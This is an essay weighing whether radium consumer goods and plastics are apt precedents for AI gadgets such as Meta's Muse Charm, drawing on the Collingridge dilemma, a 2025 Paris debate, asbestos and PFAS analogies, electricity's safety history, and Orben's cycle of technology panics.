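# Radioactive consumer products and plastics as precedents for AI gadgets

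## What is being compared: radium goods, plastics and AI gadgets

Radium and plastics were each once seen as modern materials, and manufacturers put them into many kinds of goods. Radium, a radioactive metal, went into tonics, cosmetics and luminous paint in the first half of the twentieth century. Plastics took over from ivory, glass, paper and cotton across a longer period, and their production is still growing. Both caused harms that few buyers had heard of at the time. Some critics of consumer AI now cite the two materials as precedents, meaning past cases that give a reason to expect or prevent something similar today. The simplest version of the comparison is that companies sell a new technology as modern and harmless, it spreads into ordinary goods, and its harms become apparent once it is widespread.

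One version of the comparison appears in *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, an essay from Just Security, an American forum on law and security policy. The essay notes that manufacturers already put AI into toothbrushes and children's toys, and urges legislators to act before AI becomes another thread "woven too tightly to remove". How well the pattern fits depends on the details of the two histories, which are less alike than the title suggests.

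### Two short chronologies

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898, and radium goods followed within a few years. In a history for the New-York Historical Society, Kate Burch dates the city's radium industry from 1904, when L. D. Gardner's Manhattan company was producing a radium "health" water, Liquid Sunshine, and an ink that glowed in the dark. Demand far exceeded supply. By 1915 a gram of radium cost $84,500, and many of the quack remedies contained none. Luminous paint was a better business because a dial needed so little radium. At the 1915 price, a millionth of a gram cost about eight cents. Undark, the best-known paint, dates from 1917.

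The young women who painted watch dials with radium paint began to fall ill in the early 1920s, and a well-known drinker of the radium tonic Radithor died in 1932. The health craze was over by the mid-1930s, but radioactive household goods remained on sale. Radium paint was used on clock and watch dials through the 1950s, when American shops also sold tableware with uranium in the glaze and, briefly, a toy laboratory with samples of uranium ore.

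According to Scientific American's *Plastics Started as a Sustainability Solution. What Went Wrong?*, plastics began as a response to a shortage of ivory, which led the printer John Wesley Hyatt to patent a celluloid billiard ball in 1869. Celluloid was made from plant fibre, and Bakelite, the first fully synthetic plastic, followed in 1907. American plastic output nearly tripled during the Second World War according to Scientific American, or quadrupled according to Just Security, and after the war manufacturers began using plastic for cutlery and packaging. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. The first comprehensive review of plastics' effects on the environment and human health came out in 2009, and researchers have since found microplastics in human tissue, including the placenta and the brain.

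The radium craze lasted about thirty years, and the price of the metal kept the quantities small. Plastic was cheap and reached nearly everyone. Anyone who combines the horror of radium with the scale of plastic in one argument is drawing on two different cases.

### Radiation and plastic in plain words

Radioactivity is the spontaneous breakdown of unstable atoms, which give off particles or rays as they decay. Each radioactive substance decays at a fixed rate, expressed as its half-life, the time it takes for half the atoms in a sample to decay. If the half-life is T, the fraction left after a time t is one half raised to the power t/T. For radium-226, the common form, T is about 1,600 years, so a radium clock dial from 1950 still holds about 97 per cent of its radium in 2026. The dial has probably stopped glowing, because the radiation wears out the chemical that gives off the light, and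 an owner could easily assume it is harmless.

Activity is the number of atoms in a sample that decay each second. One becquerel is one decay per second. The curie, an older unit, is 37 billion decays per second, very nearly the activity of one gram of radium. Both units describe the source, while absorbed dose describes what a body receives, measured as the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. One gray is one joule per kilogram, and a few grays to the whole body within a short time can kill.

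A small amount of radioactive material can deliver a large dose or almost none, depending on where it is. Radium gives off much of its energy as alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, so radium behind the glass of a clock delivers little to anyone in the room. If a person swallows the same amount, the body handles it much like calcium and deposits some in the bones, where it irradiates the surrounding tissue for years. The term "radioactive household goods" covers both radium clocks and radium drinks, which is one reason general statements about their danger tend to mislead.

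A polymer is a very large molecule made of repeating small units, usually in a long chain. Cotton and silk consist of natural polymers, while polyethylene, the material of most plastic bags, is synthetic. A plastic is a polymer that manufacturers can mould, generally with additives such as colorants, flame retardants and softening agents. Microplastics are plastic pieces smaller than five millimetres. Some are made at that size, and others break off larger objects or come out of synthetic clothes in the wash. Plastic does not biodegrade, so the pieces keep fragmenting, over hundreds or thousands of years by Scientific American's estimate. The number of particles could therefore keep rising long after production stopped. Researchers who find microplastics in an organ have measured exposure, but it is harder to determine whether the particles injure the organ.

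### What counts as an AI gadget

An AI gadget is a consumer product that people buy mainly for the AI model it gives access to. An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, speech or actions. Talking toys, pendants, pins and smart glasses can all qualify. A phone with a chatbot does not, nor does a toothbrush with an AI feature that few buyers care about.

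Meta, the owner of Facebook, sells two current examples. The Muse Charm went on sale in the United States in December 2026. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), it has a two-inch touchscreen, two cameras, microphones and its own 5G connection. The owner presses a button and speaks to Muse, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Muse can take notes in meetings, manage a calendar and, with the owner's approval, buy things. Meta has not said how long it keeps the audio of recorded meetings. Meta also sells Meta Glasses, from $299, which it calls "the ideal device to experience an all-day AI assistant". The glasses are a borderline case, since people buy glasses for other reasons too. Talking toys are a third example. Plush toys from the American company Curio answer a child aloud, using words generated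 by a language model.

More AI gadgets are coming. *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI wants its first device to feel like ChatGPT in physical form. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* gives a price above $300 and a possible launch in 2027. Coverage is often warm. *5 genuinely brilliant new gadgets everyone should own* (Bennett, 2026) lists "wearable AI" alongside sleep earbuds and the latest Tamagotchi.

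The gadget is only the visible part of what the customer gets. When Meta (2026) introduced Muse in September, it said that the agent and the user's data sit together on a virtual machine, in effect a rented computer elsewhere, and that a model named Muse Spark powers the agent. People can reach the agent through its own app or WhatsApp. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* lists access through iPhones, Android phones and the web. The Charm, which Meta describes as "the first device made for Muse", is another way to reach the agent.

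This separates AI gadgets from both historical cases. Throwing away a radium clock removes its radium from the house, but a customer who throws away a Charm still has a Muse account, and Meta can remotely change how Muse behaves in every Charm. A complaint about AI gadgets may therefore concern the object, such as a camera that is always within reach or a toy that a child sleeps beside, or the model, which would be just as troublesome on a phone. Banning a gadget would address the first kind of complaint but do little about the second.

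### Technological optimism

In CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (2026), the investment analyst Dan Ives predicted "more and more AI gadgets" because companies are spending trillions of dollars. He was optimistic about sales, which is different from being optimistic about the technology, and a critic of the gadgets could agree with his prediction.

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will, and that technology plays a large part in this. The stance can be stronger or weaker depending on how far good prevails, how certain this is, and how much of it is due to technology. A strong techno-optimist thinks good is bound to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks good could prevail narrowly, with technology as an important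 contributor. Danaher argues that anyone defending a version of techno-optimism must defend four claims: there are facts about how things are or will be, there are values to judge them by, good outweighs bad according to those values, and technology is a large part of the reason. He thinks the strong versions are indefensible. He finds a modest version that relies on human effort more plausible, and he thinks optimism about physical devices is most credible when good institutions exist to select and check them.

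Danaher focuses on optimism about technology as a whole and finds optimism about single gadgets less interesting. The narrower kind is the relevant one in the dispute over AI gadgets, where technological optimism is the belief that a new technology will do much more good than harm and that people can solve its problems as they appear. Someone can believe this about AI pendants without having an opinion on whether good outweighs evil in the world. The four claims still apply on this smaller scale, but the first is usually the weakest when a product is sold, because many of the relevant facts do not exist yet.

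The belief also includes two claims that are easy to confuse: that the product works and that its side effects are small. Radium paint made dials glow, but it harmed the women who applied it. Celluloid made a usable billiard ball. The radium cures for baldness and diabetes were both ineffective and harmful. A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether a Charm takes decent notes, but not what years of delegating notes, errands and small decisions do to a person, if anything. Good reviews are therefore evidence that the product works, but almost no evidence that its side effects are small.

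### Latent harm, entrenchment and the Collingridge dilemma

Side effects can escape notice at first for more than one reason. Some harm is latent, meaning that it appears long after the exposure that caused it. In the textbook case, radium in bone, a worker could feel well for years while the damage built up. Other effects appear only when a product is used in large numbers. It takes billions of plastic objects, for example, to put particles in everybody's drinking water. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this second kind of effect, observing that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

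By then the technology may be entrenched, meaning so much depends on it that removing or changing it would be very difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes entrenchment to the growing interdependence of technologies, so that people must change many others to change one that is already developed. Hospitals, clothing and food packaging, for example, now depend on plastic.

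Late knowledge and entrenchment together create the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Seventy years later the smog was obvious, but hardly anyone could do without the car. The dilemma applies to the second half of technological optimism, because entrenchment makes it harder to solve problems "as they appear".

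Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He advised keeping alternatives open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. He also doubts that people are ever as ignorant as the dilemma requires. The car was new in 1908, but the makers of the electric car of 1990 could predict a good deal from a century of motoring. Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree, and that the useful work is finding out how much can be predicted in a given case.

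Genus and Stirling note that for Collingridge himself, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, so it can be available before anyone understands the particular technology. If radium goods, plastics and AI gadgets belong to one class, the first two histories supply the kind of early information that is missing in Collingridge's dilemma. Otherwise, they may create false confidence about where the harm will come from. People who have considered the comparison hold roughly three views.

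Supporters of the comparison argue that AI gadgets are following the same course as radium goods and plastics, and that governments should restrict them now, while that is still easy to do.

Some people call the concern about AI gadgets a false alarm, meaning a warning of serious harm that later evidence shows to have been wrong. They argue that AI gadgets are unlike a poison or a pollutant, that their faults can be corrected, and that heavy restriction would do more harm than it prevented.

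Sceptics about analogy hold that the two histories prove little either way unless someone can identify a cause at work in both the past and the present case that would produce the same result in each.

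## The case that AI is repeating the history of plastics and radium

Some supporters of the comparison liken AI to plastic and others to asbestos, industrial chemicals or radium tonics, and they worry about different harms. The plastic comparison had its most public test at a 2025 debate in Paris, where the side arguing for it narrowly won.

### The Paris debate

The New York Times held the debate on Friday 13 June 2025 at VivaTech, which Forrester's *What To Expect At Viva Technology 2025* (2025) describes as the largest technology event in Europe. In The New York Times' *Is AI the New Plastic?*, three speakers argued that AI is the new plastic and three argued that it is not, for three minutes each. A jury commented, both teams replied, and the audience voted by clapping. Sophie Lambin, who ran the session with Ravi Mattu of the newspaper, warned that some speakers might argue beyond their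 own convictions. She asked the audience to reward the more compelling team, whatever their own views on AI. The first vote was too close to call. After a second, Lambin declared the side in favour the winner, but added that the side against had gained more support since the start. The vote is a fair measure of how well the teams performed, but it is poor evidence about whether AI resembles plastic.

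Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, opened for the motion. In his published text, *Is AI the New Plastic?* (2025), he says he chose that side himself. AI is the new plastic, he argued, "because our relationship to it is proving just as short-termist". In the 1950s manufacturers put plastic into everything from food packaging to furniture without understanding microplastics or ocean pollution. Companies are now putting AI into health care, lending and criminal justice because it works today, without knowing what it will do over decades. Shah compared the plastic garbage in the oceans to AI's waste, which includes heavy energy use, biased datasets and discriminatory habits in the institutions that used it. He also thinks regulation is as late for AI as it was for plastic. He wrote that the surveillance adults accept now will set their children's expectations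 of privacy, a point that applies directly to gadgets with cameras and microphones.

Some of Shah's supporting facts need correcting. He says it took 70 years to start regulating plastic seriously, which fits the American laws that Just Security lists, the Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015 and the Save Our Seas 2.0 Act of 2020. But an international ban on dumping plastic from ships took effect in 1988, and Bangladesh banned thin plastic bags in 2002. The delay isn't "identical" for AI either, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

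Shah also equates the emissions from training one large language model with the lifetime emissions of several cars. The figure almost certainly comes from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, but their estimate of about five cars was for an automated search through many model designs, not for training one model. Google researchers later found the estimate far too high even for the search. For recent models, however, "several cars" is too low. Meta put the emissions from training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, at 8,930 tonnes, or roughly 150 cars by the 2019 study's per-car figure. The claim that every piece of plastic ever made still exists is also wrong, since incinerators had burned about an eighth of all plastic waste by 2015. These errors barely affect Shah's point about hasty deployment, but the parallel with late regulation is much weaker.

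The other two speakers in favour both worked for companies that sell AI. Amr Awadallah, who founded the AI company Vectara, argued that people have misused every great power they acquired, from fire to nuclear energy, and that governments may also misuse AI in war. He blamed dynamite for ten million deaths in the First World War, but that is roughly the number of soldiers who died in it from all causes. His examples are a poor match for plastic, because a bomb does immediate, deliberate harm, while nobody intended the harm from plastic and few people noticed it.

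Sasha Rubel, who works on AI policy at Amazon Web Services, described plastic as a miracle material that freed women in particular from some domestic work. She took the comparison as a call for governments, researchers and companies to cooperate. She cited existing efforts to regulate AI as a sign that they can. The team said "We love AI" in its closing reply. Its members agreed that AI is very useful and that usefulness makes people careless, but only Shah argued that society is already repeating the old mistake.

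He had some support from the jury. One juror, who had represented a business coalition in the negotiations for a global plastics treaty, told the audience that the world had not yet learned even from plastic. The juror hoped for an agreement in Geneva that August, but the talks ended without one.

### Plastic: no way to opt out, and pollution of information

Caroline Baxter, who wrote the Just Security essay in March 2026, adds an argument that the Paris speakers hardly touched. People cannot opt out of plastic, and they are losing the ability to opt out of AI. Search engines have AI features that users cannot remove, and some phones come with an AI assistant switched on. Baxter reports that almost 65 per cent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. If so, shoppers can hardly steer the market by refusing to buy it. With the early internet, she points out, people at least knew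 when they were using it, if only from the screech of the modem. She wants rules that vary with the level of risk, as in Europe, and public libraries that teach people to recognise AI. (She dates the EU's AI Act to 2023 and the discovery of the Great Pacific Garbage Patch to 1996. The usual dates are 2024 and 1997.)

This argument suits an AI toothbrush better than an AI gadget. Someone who buys a Muse Charm knows that it contains AI. The people who have no choice are the ones nearby, such as a colleague whose voice the Charm records in a meeting, or a child whose grandparents have bought a talking toy.

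The technology writer Mark Hurst also worries about people who never chose the product. Hurst (2025) wrote *Generative AI is the new plastic* in response to OpenAI's Sora 2 and Meta's Vibes, two new tools that make videos from a short written request. One realistic fake showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shoplifting. Hurst foresees courts convicting innocent people on faked footage, or guilty people going free because nobody believes real footage any more. On this view, AI video pollutes people's minds, including the minds of those who have never made one. He borrows a phrase from the magazine *n+1*, which called AI material "a single-use plastic of the mind".

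Hurst expects this to be far worse than plastic pollution, which he calls "relatively benign." He measures neither, so the ranking is a guess. His account of how the harm occurs is more convincing, since a fake video can injure someone who has no dealings with the company that made the tool. Hurst doesn't want to abolish AI. He thinks it is harmless as a filler for routine text if people use it sparingly, but he complains that the industry is doing the opposite.

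Leon Furze, an education researcher in Australia, began calling AI-generated content "digital plastic" in 2023. In *The Semiotics of Synthetic Media*, he recalls originally defining it as a mass-produced, synthetic form of data that "doesn't degrade much over time". *GenAI as Digital Plastic* (Roe, Furze and Perkins, 2025) extends the comparison to microplastics. Fragments of AI-generated text stay online, and developers collect them in the training data for the next model. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones can make the results less varied and eventually nonsensical, an effect known as model collapse.

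Unlike plastic, however, which lasts because of its chemistry, text lasts only as long as someone stores it. Developers can also keep human writing in the training data, which makes model collapse much less likely, and models have continued to improve while AI-generated text has spread across the web. The damage to human readers may be more serious than the damage to future models. Roe and colleagues do not overstate their case, since they intend the metaphor for teaching and give the benefits about as much room as the harms. Cheap plastic brought essential goods to poor communities, and AI may do something similar for scholars who write in English as a foreign language and cannot afford an editor. Furze, in *Digital Plastic*, leaves open whether the spread of synthetic content will become an existential threat or a manageable nuisance.

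### Asbestos and forever chemicals

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders used for decades as effective fireproofing and insulation. People who inhaled the fibres could develop cancer decades later, and by then the material was inside the walls of many buildings.

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain applied the comparison to AI at a medical conference in Boston on 18 June 2019 (the date is from OR Manager's *Editor's Note*). The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* quotes him as saying that AI turns out to be everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that it may have latent bad effects that people regret when it is too late to remove it. His warning summarizes the Collingridge dilemma and includes the word "possibly", which later users of the comparison tend to drop.

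Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports a more cautious version of the comparison, in which Zittrain, talking about medicine, said AI in health care could be like asbestos if "done wrong". His example was image recognition. Students at MIT changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software identified it as guacamole with complete certainty. A hospital could find this hidden weakness by testing the software before buying it, whereas a week of testing would not have revealed the lung damage asbestos causes over thirty years.

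The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow uses the same image for a different purpose. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), on his blog Pluralistic, he calls AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He argues that AI cannot do most workers' jobs, but that salesmen can persuade employers to replace the workers anyway. He predicts that when investors lose patience, AI companies will switch off their unprofitable models, and nobody will be left to do the work because the workers will have retired or retrained. He repeated the asbestos line in January 2026, in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*.

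The asbestos image does not quite fit Doctorow's argument, because asbestos does harm by staying in the wall, while in his account the worst harm comes when AI disappears and nobody is left to do its work. Both involve dependence, though. An organisation can come to rely on AI that does a job badly if it has got rid of the people who used to do it.

Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS, or "forever chemicals", synthetic compounds that manufacturers put into raincoats, food packaging and many other goods, and that have since reached water supplies and human blood. Bogen begins in about 1961, when toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company later found signs of links to birth defects and prostate cancer but suppressed the evidence, and independent research took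 decades to catch up.

Her version adds two points to the case. First, a company may conceal a harm, knowing about it long before its customers do. Second, small exposures can add up to a harm with no identifiable victims. Bogen's example is software that ranks job applicants. An outright rejection is easy to see, but the damage is harder to notice when a program always ranks certain applicants a little lower. If it cuts their chance of an interview from 10 per cent to 9, about ten in every thousand such applicants will lose an interview, and none of them will be able to tell that the program was the reason.

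Small doses of PFAS add up because the body gets rid of them slowly, but whether the effects of AI gadgets also accumulate is an open question. One odd remark from a talking toy may have no effect on a child, and it is unclear whether a thousand would. Until someone shows that the effects accumulate, the comparison with chemicals can support no more than a suspicion. Bogen herself notes other limits to the comparison. Regulators deal with a reasonably finite set of chemicals, while AI models keep multiplying, and a minor change can make a model much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a program that produces text also raises questions about free expression that restricting a solvent does not.

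### Radium tonics

The radium version has fewer advocates. *Computational Quackery*, an essay from 2026, compares the rush to use language models for everything with the trade in radioactive cures a century earlier. The essayist puts the emphasis on advertising. William Bailey, who sold Radithor, offered it for a growing list of complaints that passed 150 by 1930. Pittsburgh's Standard Chemical Company, the first successful commercial producer of radium in the United States, promoted its healing powers faster than scientists could test them. Nor did Bailey hide the main ingredient. His bottles carried the words "certified radioactive water", and customers took that as a recommendation. (The essayist credits Oak Ridge National Laboratory with a well-known collection of these products. It belongs to a neighbouring organisation, Oak Ridge Associated Universities.)

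The essayist's argument about AI relies mainly on a *Harvard Business Review* article by Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport. They describe a health care provider that receives long legal documents from insurers. The provider knows that the insurers generate them with AI, and because so many arrive, it uses AI to review them too. Errors can grow with each pass, and no human reads the documents in full. This is a real problem, and a company might not notice the harm for some time.

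The step from there to radium is weak. The essayist treats words such as "decay" and "crumble" in reports about AI in business as evidence that AI rots organisations as radium rotted the people who drank it. But journalists chose those words, which could equally describe disorganisation that has nothing to do with AI. The parallel with the marketing is much better, because sellers of both products made very broad promises before anyone had tested them. Radium also had a good use, in treating cancer, and the essayist expects language models to turn out to have valuable uses too.

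### Useless products and useful ones with side effects

Critics often combine the radium and plastic versions of this argument, though they rest on different objections. The objection to radium tonics, the quackery argument, is that they cured nothing and so had no benefit to set against their harm. Plastic is open to a side-effect argument instead. It is cheap and does almost everything its makers promised, so people use so much of it that its unwanted effects become serious.

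The two complaints call for different remedies. A government can deal with quackery by making sellers prove their claims. That would have stopped Radithor but not plastic bags, which do carry shopping. The complaints also conflict on entrenchment. People can give up a useless product fairly easily once they find out about it, as they gave up radium tonics, but they build their lives around useful ones. A critic who holds both that AI is worthless and that nobody will be able to get rid of it has to explain why anyone would keep it. Doctorow's explanation is that the workers have already left, but most writers who combine the two complaints don't offer one.

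By 2026, the quackery argument is a poor description of what AI models can do. In *Cognitive Pollution* (2026), a programmer who also writes about teaching describes using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to get three small interactive exercises for programming notebooks working in under two hours, and a fourth in another 15 minutes. The programmer estimates that writing them by hand would have taken at least a couple of frustrating days. This is one person's account of some prototypes, whose code the programmer understands only in outline, but it is enough to rule out the claim that the technology does nothing. The comparison with radium water would have to start from that claim. Pluralistic itself calls AI a collection of "useful (sometimes very useful) tools". In June 2026, in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow was still making the narrower claim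 that AI cannot do what its salesmen promise employers.

A gadget can be pointless even if the AI model behind it is capable, so gadgets have to be judged separately. A pendant that does slowly what its owner's phone already does well is a waste of money. The quackery argument may also fit a toy whose maker claims, without evidence, that it helps children learn. It fits a device that takes accurate notes much less well. Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* describes Meta's smart glasses as a success, with the company expanding its production capacity to 20 million or more by the end of 2026. Sales alone prove little, since radium sold well too. But the same roundup describes a wearable from Bee, which Amazon bought, that links to its owner's email and calendar and takes spoken commands. An owner would notice its failures much more easily than those of a cure for tiredness.

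The side-effect argument holds even if AI is useful, and it gets stronger as AI improves. *Cognitive Pollution*, an essay by a programmer, states that AI is useful and already causing harm. It compares using AI to flying across the Atlantic. One passenger's emissions do no measurable damage but several billion people's do, and the programmer still plans to fly. Telling people not to use AI would therefore be about as effective as telling them not to fly. The programmer's brother died of an asbestos cancer decades after cleaning a sawmill as a teenager, and the programmer expects it to take about as long to learn what chatbots designed to hold users' attention have taught young men about women.

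A person can accept the whole comparison between AI and plastic and still welcome AI. Kevin Gold, who teaches computer science at Boston University, drew the comparison in *AI as Plastic* in 2023 and was mostly cheerful about it. He likened ChatGPT to a plastic fork, which breaks easily but is cheap enough for occasions when nobody would provide metal ones, and he thought plastic had changed life mostly for the better. His picture of AI as flimsy is now outdated.

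### The argument as premises and a conclusion

A version that uses the better parts of these texts, and does not depend on AI being useless, runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies sold radium goods and plastics widely before the public understood their long-term effects.
2. The harms were slow or thinly spread, so buyers could not detect them, and sellers had a financial reason not to look for them or not to report them.
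3. When a product was useful, people came to depend on it, and by the time the evidence was clear it was very hard to remove.
4. Companies are now selling AI gadgets whose long-term effects nobody knows, and they have the same financial reason not to look.
5. Restricting the gadgets costs little today and will cost much more once people depend on them.
6. Governments should therefore restrict them now, without waiting for proof of harm.

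The claim about dependence comes from plastic and asbestos, and radium tonics don't support it. The claim that restriction would cause little disruption today is quite plausible for pendants and pins, which few people rely on yet. It is less plausible for the models behind them, which are what most of these writers are worried about. Doctorow is writing about jobs, Hurst about online video and Furze about text, and none of these problems depends on gadgets.

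The larger difficulty is that people don't know the long-term effects of any new product at first, and many such products turned out to be harmless. Supporters therefore need some reason to expect latent harm from AI gadgets in particular. Candidates include the loss of skills that Baxter fears among students who never learn to write an essay unaided. But a lack of evidence today is consistent with both latent harm and safety. Early signs would help to tell the two apart. DuPont saw such a sign in its rats decades before the public heard about PFAS, and Baxter believes that AI companies, too, are well aware of what their products might do. If she is right, their records may already contain some of the evidence that could settle the matter.

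## The case that the comparison is a false alarm

People who reject the comparison with radium and plastic also argue from history, but they cite different examples. At The New York Times' debate in Paris, the team against the motion offered electricity as a better precedent. It also pointed to the laws that governments were already writing and credited AI with saving energy. A fourth argument, which hardly came up in Paris, is that people have feared most new technologies and most of those fears proved largely unfounded.

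### Electricity as the better precedent

"AI is not the new plastic, it's the old electricity," said Shingai Manjengwa, who worked on education at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In the early days of electricity, she said, untrained installers put up bare copper wires, nobody controlled the voltage, and people died. Then electricity became an ordinary part of life. Electricians now train for a regulated profession, appliances carry safety labels, and the holes in a socket are too small for a child's finger. She thinks AI is still in the bare-wire phase and will become safer in the same way.

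The history broadly supports her. In October 1889 a lunchtime crowd in New York watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in the wires above the street, and within months the city was cutting down dangerous overhead lines. Insurers, who were paying for electrical fires, backed a testing laboratory in 1894. A national electrical code followed in 1897, only 15 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan. But the code did not require childproof sockets in new homes until 2008.

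The other team replied that governments can control a power station, whereas a student can run AI in a dormitory. This point is fair for AI models that anyone can download but weak for gadgets, because a Muse Charm depends on Meta's computers much as a lamp depends on a power station. Amr Awadallah added that hanging wires still kill people in Egypt, his home country. This shows that safety standards protect people only where somebody enforces them.

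A better reply is that an electric shock kills at once and leaves little doubt about the cause, so engineers could learn from each death what to fix. They cannot learn this way from latent harm. Electricity caused latent harm too, because power stations burned coal. The smoke damaged lungs, forests and the climate, and safer sockets could not have prevented this damage. The United States did not pass a national programme to control acid rain until 1990, more than a century after Edison's station opened, and coal still generates about a third of the world's electricity.

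Electricity is therefore a reassuring precedent for faults that people notice quickly, but a worrying one for faults that are harder to spot. If a talking toy swears at a child, a parent may hear it, and the company can correct the model that week. If the toy gradually makes the child less patient with other children, who do not always answer kindly, people may not realize that the toy caused the change.

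### Regulation during development

Siddhi Pal, who studied AI and labour markets at Interface, a Brussels think tank, argued that AI differs from plastic in an important way: who decides, and when. She said campaigners, academics and regulators are involved in AI before the damage becomes irreversible, whereas plastic spread for decades with no public say in its development. Her main example was the EU's AI Act, whose first rules took effect in February 2025 and banned eight kinds of practice, including the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

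Pal was right that the law came early, but its deadlines have proved easy to push back. The main rules for "high-risk" AI were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

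Pal's other example is weaker. More than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Pal said that Google cancelled the contract, but Google completed it and did not renew it. The protest also led Google to promise in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but the company withdrew that promise in February 2025, four months before the debate.

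Even a law passed in time can ban only the harms its drafters thought of. The AI Act's drafters knew about facial-recognition databases because companies had already built them. But early regulation can also require companies to look for unexpected effects and report them, which would shorten the delay between harm and discovery. If DuPont had been required to publish its findings in rats, the public might have learned of them decades earlier. Pal's argument is therefore stronger for rules that create such duties than for rules that only list forbidden uses.

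### Energy savings and substitutes

Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, argued that people can replace plastic with greener materials but nothing can replace AI in fighting climate change. A household with solar panels can use AI to forecast its production and consumption, and avoid buying electricity when it is dirty and expensive. A thermostat that learns how a room warms and cools can cut the room's energy use by 20 to 30 per cent, he said. Schneider sells energy-management equipment, so it has a commercial interest in these uses of AI.

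The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that existing uses of AI, if widely adopted, could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent of the energy sector's total, several times what it expected data centres to emit. The agency added that nothing yet ensured this adoption. It also expected data centres to more than double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Pal told the audience that better management could cut data-centre emissions by 10 to 20 per cent. If electricity use doubled and its sources stayed the same, even a 20 per cent cut would leave those emissions 60 per cent higher.

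Rambach credited these savings to "simple AI", which he distinguished from generative AI, the kind that produces text and speech. AI gadgets depend on generative AI. A smart thermostat's usefulness is a good reason to buy one, but it has little bearing on whether a pendant that records conversations is harmless.

Rambach's claim about plastic is also doubtful. He asked who in the audience had given up plastic straws, which are among the easiest plastic objects to do without. Fanran Meng and colleagues reported in 2024 that plastic caused lower greenhouse-gas emissions than the alternatives in 15 of the 16 uses they compared. If Rambach is right that nothing can replace AI, that is a good reason not to ban it, but it also means that AI is entrenched and mistakes with it will be harder to undo.

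### Recurring panics about technology

Nanette Lafond-Dufour of the advertising group Publicis, a juror in Paris, complained that the debaters had discussed what was possible and neglected what was probable. Past alarms seem to offer a way to estimate what is probable. If most fears about new technology proved exaggerated, this one probably will too.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) includes the alarm over radio as one example. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if radio drama replaced their children's phones.

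Orben, a psychologist, thinks such episodes follow a cycle of four stages:

1. *Panic creation.* A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. Adults assume that it acts on all children in the same way, and they connect it with some trend that already worries them, such as crime or depression.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain attention by confronting the industry, and it is easier to blame a technology than to deal with inequality or poor schools. They leave the search for answers to scientists, who gain funding and prestige.
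3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers have no general theory to start from, so they begin again with each technology. At first they ask whether it harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children, which content and which uses matter.
4. *No progress, then a new panic.* The research is too slow to guide policy. Another technology arrives, the worry moves to that, and the cycle restarts.

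The cycle is "Sisyphean" because researchers have to keep starting over, like Sisyphus in the Greek myth, who has to push a boulder uphill again and again.

Orben argues that these fears faded because people found something newer to worry about, and that the evidence seldom settled whether the fears were justified. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for maladjusted children, and his book helped to bring in restrictive laws. Aggression among teenagers remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games. This is some evidence that comics were not the main cause, but no study ended the worry by showing that comics were harmless.

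Citing Orben only to dismiss a warning leaves out half of her argument. She thinks somebody will eventually invent a truly harmful technology, and she cites Collingridge on the danger of waiting until it is entrenched. But she considers the precautionary principle too extreme, because it requires companies to show that a product is harmless and tends to neglect the product's benefits. She suggests instead that experts recommend policies early, on incomplete evidence, while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes.

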